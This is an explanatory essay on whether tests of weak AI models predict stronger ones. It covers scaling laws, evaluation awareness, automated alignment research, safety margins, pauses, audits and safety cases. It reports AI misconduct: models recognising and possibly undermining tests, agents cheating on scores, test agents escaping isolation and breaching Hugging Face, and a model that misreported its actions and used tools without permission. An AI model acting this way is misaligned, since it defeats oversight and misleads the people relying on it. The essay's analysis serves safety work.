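Companies could improve those odds if tests on weak AIs predicted how a stronger one would behave. Fermi's group could trust their small trials because the same law governed neutrons on both sides of the critical point, the readings showed how far away that point was, and uranium behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

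AI developers have a law that holds across a wide range of model sizes, but it predicts only how well a model predicts text. They have no agreed measure of how close a model is to being able to take over, and their models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

### What scaling laws predict

A large language model first learns by predicting text. It reads a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions.

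A scaling law relates this loss to the size of the model and the amount of training. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a limited model and limited training. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so the formula also shows how best to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more text.

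Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the constants. With their values, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens should have a loss of

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658 = 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53.

The last column below converts the loss to a probability, e^(−*L*), a kind of average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct token.

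| Parameters | Training tokens | Arithmetic operations | Predicted loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 | 8.0% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 11.9% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.97 | 13.9% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 15.3% |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.82 | 16.2% |

Hoffmann and colleagues built the 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, to test their results. They trained it with the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, and it predicted text better in every category they compared. The smaller experiments had correctly shown that Gopher was too big for its budget.

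### How far the forecasts reach

Some forecasts of loss have been about as good as Fermi's forecast of the critical layer. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a model page from the open research project Marin, the team registered a forecast before training its largest model, which had 25 billion parameters. The forecast, based on runs that used 300 times less computing, was within 0.2% of the final loss. Most of this loss is the floor *E*, which training cannot reduce. By the constants above, the error would be about 2% of the part that scale can still change, which is less striking but still very good.

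Other forecasts have done worse. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to only those runs in the original data that used less computing, then used it to predict the rest, which used up to 50 times as much as the largest run fitted. The predictions were noticeably worse than the fit, and they worsened as the gap in computing widened. Li and Maddison's own formula treats training as a series of noisy steps towards the bottom of a bowl. It extrapolated better, up to 1,000 times beyond the computing used to fit it, though only for models of up to 2 billion parameters.

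Small trials also have to be done carefully. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. Training depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. When the team tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they found no law. With 64 combinations a rough law appeared, and with 256 it became accurate. Small models were more sensitive to these settings. About 8% of combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A researcher who tried too few combinations on small models might wrongly conclude that their results can't be used to predict those of large ones.

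The stated margins of error have been unreliable too. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann's team had reported confidence intervals so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs, when the team probably had fewer than 500. The program that fitted the formula had stopped too early, which made the intervals too narrow and distorted the formula's constants. The faulty formula gave an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected one agrees with the 20 used to train Chinchilla. The mistake did little damage because Hoffmann's team had two other methods to check against.

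### Average error and particular abilities

Forecasting a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Chinchilla beat Gopher by an average of 7.6 percentage points on an exam covering 57 subjects, but did worse in four of them. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed earlier data on how task performance changes as loss falls. Performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

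One reason is that many tests give no credit for being nearly right. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Someone who saw only the final scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly, though the model had been improving steadily.

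Marin's team deals with this by first forecasting the probabilities that a model gives to correct answers, which improve smoothly even while its test scores are no better than guessing. They then convert the probabilities into scores with a curve fitted to other models. This is sensible, but fitting the curve requires a test for the ability and some models that already have it, so the method doesn't work for an ability that no model has yet shown.

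Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a more encouraging finding, that models trained on the same data to the same loss seem to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. A developer could therefore learn about a new design from any older model that had reached the same loss. But a model that reaches a lower loss than any earlier one has no older model to compare it with, and its abilities are the ones people most need to forecast.

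Later training makes the forecast harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that this training can bring out hidden abilities, so that models with similar computing budgets perform very differently.

Scaling laws are even less informative about a model's motives. A model that predicts text well can predict what either an honest person or a swindler would write, and the laws don't indicate which of them the model will act like after further training.

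Small tests can miss rare harmful behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in a million requests, a test with 10,000 requests has only a 1% chance of catching it, but a billion requests would produce it about 1,000 times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring how likely each of many prompts was to draw out a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably as they tried more prompts, which let them forecast dangerous responses at up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. However, the method only extrapolates to more use of the same model, so it doesn't predict how a more capable model will behave.

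### No critical size to count down to

AI developers have no equivalent of Fermi's countdown. They can plot scores on dozens of tests, but they have no theory for predicting which combination of scores would mean a model could take over. A model's ability to take over also depends on things outside it, such as what it can access, how well people defend their computers and whether other AIs would help it.

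The loss is also a poor warning instrument because it levels off as models grow, whereas the pile's neutron count rose faster and faster. Between the two largest models in the table, computing grows about 200-fold while the loss falls by less than 0.1. If a dangerous ability appeared in that range, the loss curve would not show it.

Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, might eventually lead to a better theory. The Chicago group could apply their measurements of delayed neutrons in small samples to a full-sized pile because the mechanism was the same in both. To do the same for AI, researchers would have to find what produces deception inside small models and have good reason to expect the same mechanism in larger ones.

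Carlsmith is hopeful about interpretability but sees two possible obstacles. A superhuman system might use concepts that people cannot understand, and some of what a model computes may have no explanation much simpler than the computation itself. He also suggests ways around opaque models, such as building an AI agent from separate parts that communicate in a form people can read, or replacing today's methods with a more transparent kind of AI.

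### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI and found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run.

How much this weakens a test depends on which situations the model recognises. Suppose a badly aligned model misbehaves in 5% of the tests it mistakes for real use, and never in those it recognises as tests. The table gives its chance of passing 100 tests in a row.

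| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of passing all 100 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% |
| 20.6% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 100% | 100% |

Recognition is unlikely to be random. If it were, a rise from 2% to 20.6% would do little harm, because the remaining tests would almost certainly expose the model. But a capable model would probably find the strangest scenarios easiest to recognise, such as those that offer it a chance to seize power, and these are the ones developers most need to be realistic. If a model recognises every test, a perfect score is no evidence, much as the result of the last trial before Trinity was no evidence if Kistiakowsky was right about its instruments.

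Researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness follows a scaling law. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claims that it does, based on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. But the study left out the Qwen models because their results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen and found no simple trend.

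The 2026 study used probes, simple programs that predict from a model's internal activity whether it is reading a test. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the best probe's score was 0.71 for the smallest model, rose to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and reached 0.73 at 32 billion. In the Gemma 2 family, it fell steadily from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion.

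The falling scores are not necessarily reassuring, because a probe can fail either when the model doesn't distinguish tests from ordinary use or when it does so in a way the probe can't detect. The earlier study's trend is also less convincing because a model family it excluded doesn't fit. For now, nobody can use small models to forecast how often a much larger one will recognise a test.

### Ten failures and their repair

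The best recent evidence for transfer comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, power seeking, invented facts and harmful answers to disguised requests.

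Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour and saw its scores on three to five public tests. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model starts at 40% on a test and reaches 85%, it has gained 45 of a possible 60 points, or 75%. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean across the tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so they could not succeed by doing well on just one. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that the best methods achieved between 26% and 96% of the possible improvement, depending on the failure.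 Twenty-eight human researchers, who each had up to eight hours but could not revise their ideas after seeing results, did worse on all seven failures they tried.

The methods transferred in several ways:

- For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen.
- In simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour, the chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison.
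- The methods still worked when the researchers used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The size of the step matters. Marin's team extrapolated a loss across a 300-fold increase in computing, while a model 4.7 times as large needs about 22 times the computing if training data grows in proportion to model size. The researchers also retrained each larger model and measured the result, so they could have seen a failure and corrected it. They showed that a recipe developed on one model can work on a somewhat larger one, but not that anyone could safely skip the measurement.

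In a further experiment, a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it found 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. But Sonnet was only slightly weaker than Opus, scoring 156 on a general capability index compared with 158. It also worked directly on the simulated conversations that produced the final score, which the main study had used as an independent check.

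Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced an earlier study on the same question, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AIs more capable than themselves. The company's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that AI agents did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. It also reports that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned work than single agents. A company that tests its AIs one at a time could therefore miss a problem that appears only when they work together, as NASA missed the shaking on Apollo 6.

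Methods with equal test scores can also behave differently. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only unusual methods, which did at least as well as the usual ones on the tests where the agents were trying to improve scores. In the simulated conversations, though, the unusual method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, and the unusual method for flattery did worse. The researchers also found that improving the score on only one test did not produce a result that generalised. Los Alamos measured implosions with several instruments for a similar reason.

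A monitor found the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not hold for agents that try harder.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about mistakes that involve no cheating. They argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers could make systematic errors on such tasks that neither people nor other AIs notice, leaving developers confident in an AI that was not aligned. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing failures that already had tests. Their result is therefore encouraging for known, measurable failures but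 provides little evidence about others.

### Pope's case for transfer

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that new capabilities have generally worked well with the alignment methods developers already had, and he expected this to continue. For example, he thought that if an automated search designed a model, developers could still use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. He accepted that some methods would need adjusting, but regarded this as ordinary engineering. He also thought progress towards general AI had been fast but fairly smooth, and put the risk of catastrophe at around 5%.

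Yudkowsky often compares AI training with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. Pope replies that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for caring about it. Language models learn about human values from their training text, and developers can directly reward them for acting on those values.

This is a good answer to the claim that training cannot give an AI the right aims. It is weaker on whether developers can tell that the training has worked, because they can reward only the behaviour they see. If an AI learns to hide its cheating, the rewards may reinforce the hiding.

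Pope's record of past successes has a similar limit. It shows that alignment methods kept working as models changed in design and size, but all of those models were too weak to take over, so it does not show that the methods would work on an AI that could. The record is mixed even for weak models. Carlsmith notes that developers still cannot stop people from tricking models into harmful answers, although the models are able to refuse, developers can recognise the failures, and testing for them is safe. Pope's argument is strongest for the next modest step in capability, where the new model resembles the last one and people can still correct it.

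### Carlsmith's leap from safe to dangerous situations

Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes", because developers can safely test an AI only where bad behaviour would do limited harm, but must then rely on it to behave well where it could take control.

He does not think this alone makes the problem very hard. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, even though the friend has never had one. An AI also doesn't need to behave well in every imaginable dangerous situation, only in those it will actually meet. But five things make the leap harder:

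- People may misjudge an AI's behaviour, for instance because its work is too complicated to check.
- They may recognise bad behaviour and still be unable to train it away.
- They may lack the right test situations. Tasks that take months are too slow for large amounts of training, and nobody can yet test how an AI would act if it were much more intelligent.
- The AI may deliberately undermine the tests.
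- Nobody understands the AI's internal workings well enough to predict what it will do.

AIs also become harder to test safely as they improve. An AI that is very good at persuasion might be dangerous to talk to, and one that is very good at hacking might be dangerous to run on an ordinary network. In 2026, some tests that developers had meant to isolate reached real computer systems.

In Carlsmith's approach, developers first get the AI to follow instructions in safe situations and make sure that it isn't faking. They then study what might change when the AI enters dangerous situations, and write instructions that clearly forbid seizing power. Carlsmith expects writing the instructions to be the easiest part.

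Ruling out faking would make an AI more like Fermi's pile. Its behaviour could still change when it moved to dangerous situations, but the AI would not be trying to hide the change. Developers could then look for similar changes in safe situations, for example by giving the AI more authority in a setting where it can do little damage. Carlsmith admits the known ways of ruling out faking could easily fail.

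He relies heavily on what he calls behavioural science. Researchers can run an AI through an enormous number of situations, find one where it misbehaves, and change one detail at a time until they know the cause. They can never study people this thoroughly. This could well make up for some missing theory, as thousands of ground tests did for the F-1 engine. But the comparison holds only for AIs that don't adjust their behaviour to the test, which was not a concern when Rocketdyne set off bombs inside the engine's combustion chamber.

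Like Kokotajlo, Carlsmith expects more than one such leap, though he thinks success on the first would help with the rest.

### Evidence that would favour each

Pope and Carlsmith differ on how much should change when an AI becomes able to take over, but they do not directly contradict each other. Carlsmith thinks the leap may be manageable, and Pope does not claim that alignment methods never need work. Some experiments could help to settle their disagreement.

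| Question | Result that would favour Pope | Result that would favour Carlsmith's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Does behaviour depend on whether a model thinks the situation is real? | It behaves equally well either way | It behaves worse when it thinks the situation is real |
| Can developers forecast a new model's misbehaviour before they train it? | Several generations stay within the stated errors | Models misbehave in ways the forecasts left out |
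| Can testers find hidden aims that colleagues have deliberately trained into a model? | They find them as often in stronger models | They miss more of them as models improve |
| Do repairs survive long training on other tasks? | They last, with minor adjustments | They fade, or survive only on the original tests |

A good score on a test that the model recognises is not evidence either way, because an aligned AI and a deceptive one would both score well. Forecasts would be more informative if developers published them before training, as Marin's team did for loss, since it is easy to explain a model's behaviour afterwards. The question about repairs should be the easiest to answer with present models, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

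## Margins, stopping rules and safety cases for advanced AI

Throughout 2026, developers trained more capable models without waiting for the results of such experiments and without being able to forecast how those models would behave. Safety therefore depended heavily on how much room they left for error and on whether they were able and willing to stop in time.

### Acting before the dangerous level

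A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises to have certain safeguards ready. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and both during development and before release for a Critical one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares several developers' policies and finds that they include conditions for halting development if the safeguards are inadequate.

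A threshold provides margin only if it is far enough below the dangerous level. Suppose a developer tests for some ability every two months and needs another two months to repair any fault. If the ability doubles every four months, it could double between the last reassuring test and the end of the repair, so the threshold should be no higher than half the dangerous level. In general, the highest safe threshold is

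dangerous level × 2^(−*t*/4),

where *t* is the number of months between tests plus the number a repair takes. If repairs took six months, the threshold would have to be a quarter of the dangerous level.

A realistic doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, is about four months, which the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in 2026. The time needed to repair a faulty model is harder to establish. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults in its behaviour. By early December it had published safety reports on GPT-6.2, so a replacement took at most about ten weeks. If task lengths double every four months, they would grow by nearly half in that time.

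That fits within one doubling, but tests had found that fault. An unnoticed fault uses up margin while nobody is working on a repair. The formula also requires knowing the dangerous level, which nobody knows for takeover.

Hanford's extra tubes could make up for lost neutrons whatever the cause. The nearest equivalent for AI is to restrict what a model can access, which limits the damage whether it misbehaves because of a badly chosen reward, a hidden aim or a mistake. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. This margin shrinks once the company releases a model, because customers want it to use the internet and their files.

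### No counterpart to the delayed neutrons

Fermi's group could use the delayed-neutron fraction to work out how slowly the reaction would grow and roughly where slow growth would end, but AI developers have measured nothing comparable.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposed industry-wide thresholds based mainly on perplexity. Perplexity is e^*L*, where *L* is the loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the uncertainty about the next token is the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Like the loss, perplexity levels off as models grow. By the corrected Chinchilla constants, it would fall only from 7.2 for a model with 70 billion parameters to 6.5 for one with a trillion.

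OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Even a perfect measure of perplexity would not show what a model aims to do. OpenAI would therefore combine perplexity with other evaluations, and wants the first threshold to depend on how well developers can monitor a model.

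In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes all its alignment measurements as proxies and treats how well they carry over to unfamiliar situations as an open question. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite from models that behave better when they think they are being tested. So developers cannot correct a test score simply by assuming that real behaviour will be somewhat worse.

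Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. Amodei fears that the feedback from using AI to improve AI could run out of control. METR reported in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

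If each generation of models takes 120 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by only 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. But if AIs learned to build their successors in a week, even a 14-day wait would triple the length of the cycle. Delayed neutrons limit the growth of a nuclear chain reaction in much the same way.

Delayed neutrons stop limiting how fast a chain reaction grows once the prompt neutrons can sustain it alone. A waiting period for new AI models would similarly fail if older models, which are free to keep working, could sustain rapid progress by themselves. Nobody has measured how close older models are to doing this. A company can also shorten or skip the waiting period, whereas a reactor operator cannot make the delayed neutrons come sooner.

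### Audit, rewind and try again

Even with too little margin, developers may be able to correct a fault and try again. The Anthropic researcher Samuel Bowman built a plan around this in 2025. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* takes its name from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. The plan is for early AI systems that are roughly as capable as human experts:

1. Start with a model that has learned to predict text.
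2. Train it further to be helpful, honest and harmless.
3. Audit it at several points during this training, using many methods at once. Some auditors examine the model's internal workings while others try to provoke bad behaviour.
4. If there is a warning sign, look for the cause, for instance in the training records or in earlier saved versions of the model.
5. Go back to a version from before the fault, change the training and continue from there.
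6. Repeat until the audits find nothing. If the same failures keep returning, change the plan.
7. Release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. After a serious warning sign, return to step 4.

Bowman doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. He expects the work to look more like today's machine learning than like aerospace engineering, though the history of the F-1 engine suggests that aerospace engineers have relied on trial and error too.

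*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar cycle at OpenAI that year. Staff trying out a model built for very long tasks saw it take unwanted actions that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, improved the training and added a monitor that could interrupt the model. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

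The plan's main assumption is that some known method would reveal any misalignment serious enough to cause irreparable harm, and would do so before the harm happened. Bowman thinks that half a dozen good methods together should be reliable enough, though no single one is. If six methods each miss 30% of bad models and fail independently, all six will miss the same model only about once in 1,400 cases. But if 5% of bad models share some trait that defeats every method, such as the ability to recognise any test, then about 5% get through, and adding more methods of the same kind hardly helps.

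Bowman himself points out that repeated attempts also carry a danger. A fix may hide a fault from the audits instead of removing it, so a model that passes after many rounds may have passed only because the audits cannot detect its faults. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a misaligned model that the audits cannot detect, and the audits catch every other misaligned model. If 60% of attempts produce an aligned model, about 3% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If only 10% do, the figure rises to about 17%, even though the audits are the same. Repeated failures before a pass are therefore a bad sign, because they suggest that aligned models are rare.

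Those figures assume that the chance of a hidden fault stays at 2%, but training directly against an audit could raise it. OpenAI advises developers not to let automated graders see a model's written reasoning during training, because a model that loses reward for admitting to a bad plan may learn to leave the admission out. OpenAI found that it had accidentally let graders see this reasoning while training some recent models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside safety group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the accident had not made the models harder to monitor. Still, an accident like this could easily weaken an audit without anyone realising.

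Bowman would test the audits by having researchers deliberately build a misaligned model to get past them. If they succeed, the audits need work, but he would treat their failure as only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. He also expects the whole plan to become unreliable for systems well beyond human ability, which might find ways around the audits that no human tester would think of. Such a system might also prevent its developers from rewinding it, leaving them unable to send a repair, as Viking 1's engineers were.

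### What developers stopped in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This led to several of the year's stops.

| When | What the company stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI: staff access to a long-running model | Unwanted actions that tests had missed | Until the new safeguards were ready |
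| July to August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in; signs that its next model, Astra, might be a Critical hacker | Two weeks |
| From 20 September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the live internet | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception than the previous model, and acting without permission | Permanent for this version |
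| November | Anthropic: initial training of its next model | A stricter safety standard; no incident | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold when the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. Anthropic announced at the end of that month that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

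OpenAI writes that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other companies were following comparable standards. Less than two weeks before the pause, OpenAI had promised to slow or stop work on any system it could not adequately safeguard, and it kept the promise. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic used its delay to move more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

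The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes used outside tools without asking, even when this might be unsafe. Internal tests caught these faults before any customer had the model, which is how a stopping rule should work. But customers dislike an assistant that misleads them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as a normal product choice, so the case doesn't show that a company would hold back a dangerous model that its customers loved. OpenAI also hopes to reuse the base model with different training.

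Some of the evidence is clearly unfavourable. OpenAI tightened its security in August, after the break-in, but a month later another model got out through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The companies mostly stopped because something had already gone wrong, which works only if the first serious failure is survivable. Anthropic's November delay is the best counterexample.

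OpenAI's detection has improved. When it replayed the July incident through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The September escape was a fairer test, because OpenAI already knew about the July incident when it ran the replay. The system flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

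IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. It uses a system called Control Room, which does not depend on the individual research projects. Most of the delay comes before the order. The August rules aim for an alert within 30 minutes, then give staff another 30 to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. A model could therefore act for about an hour. A response within that time would have been fast enough in July, but would be too slow for an attack that succeeds in minutes.

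Companies can also change their own rules. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. George Mueller also set aside his requirement of two successful flights before putting a crew on the Saturn V, but he did so after engineers had explained the faults and tested the repairs. Anthropic's exception depends on its lead over competitors, which has no bearing on whether a model is safe.

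The November delay shows that Anthropic still sometimes pauses. Amodei wants the law to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. However, he calls a halt to all AI development "infeasible and undesirable", as Ortutay reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI also wants common standards, so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Neither proposal was in force by early December.

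### Claim, argument and evidence

A rule that a company can waive is stronger if the company has to explain in writing why it may proceed. That explanation can take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A case for one setting may fail in another, so *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about deployment in a given context. The paper notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

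Here is a small invented example:

- **Claim:** a model cannot reach the internet during training.
- **Argument:** the only route out is through one gateway, and the gateway blocks every connection.
- **Evidence:** the gateway's settings, and a week of attempts by other strong models to get through it, all of which failed.

The claim could be false even if the evidence about the gateway is excellent, because there might be another route. The model that escaped on 20 September found one in DNS. Writing the argument down does not prevent such an oversight, but it lets a critic see that the argument depends on the words "the only route" and look for others.

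Eight days after that escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring a structured safety document, or safety case, to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The document would cover how the training discourages bad behaviour and how the company isolates and monitors the model. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, from the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, describes the process. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

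These rules are sensible, and some have worked before. Four men had to agree before the Trinity shot, and Fermi's safety rod dropped automatically. A dissent report might have helped before STS-1, when managers reportedly put the risk of losing the crew at a thousandth of their engineers' estimate.

The proposal covers reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to finish the run. Amodei's proposals would require outside tests and let regulators block training. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced safety cases, but it treats the rigour of aviation or nuclear power as a distant goal because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways at each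 new level of ability.

### A case for a system that could win

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe: that it is unable to, that controls are strong enough to stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

A model's inability to cause a catastrophe is the easiest safety claim to test, but the model might deliberately do badly on the tests. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out a catastrophic ability or this kind of deception. Those developers would need further evidence that the model was really trying, or would have to rely on controls.

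Once an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, its safety case has to rest on trustworthiness. Arguments that it is unable to take over, or that controls would stop it, no longer hold, since by definition it would succeed if it tried. AI advisers could help to establish that the AI is trustworthy, but people would first need a reason to trust the advisers.

Nobody can test this kind of trustworthiness at full scale and survive a bad result. The developers would have to list how the real situation differs from their tests and show that none of the differences matters. NASA's engineers missed one such difference, the air that surrounded the Saturn V's igniter lines during ground tests. For an AI, the most important difference is that in the real situation it could win against humans, and no safe test can reproduce this unless the AI is mistaken about its situation. An explanation of how its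 aims arise and what would change them could make up for the missing test, but interpretability research has not yet produced one.

The developers would also have to show that their tests could have revealed a problem. They could train hidden aims into other models of similar ability and see whether auditors find them. Without such a check, a clean audit might be as uninformative as the last implosion trial before Trinity. By Kistiakowsky's account, Bethe found that even a perfect implosion would have produced the same readings in that trial. Accurate forecasts for earlier models would also help, though those models would have been weaker.

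Even a good safety case would leave some chance of failure, and it should state how large that chance is. A test pilot might agree to a 1% risk, but the same risk from advanced AI would fall on everyone. OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it. To keep that commitment, it would have to cancel a training run whose safety case was too weak, even if every test had gone well and a competitor was about to start its own.
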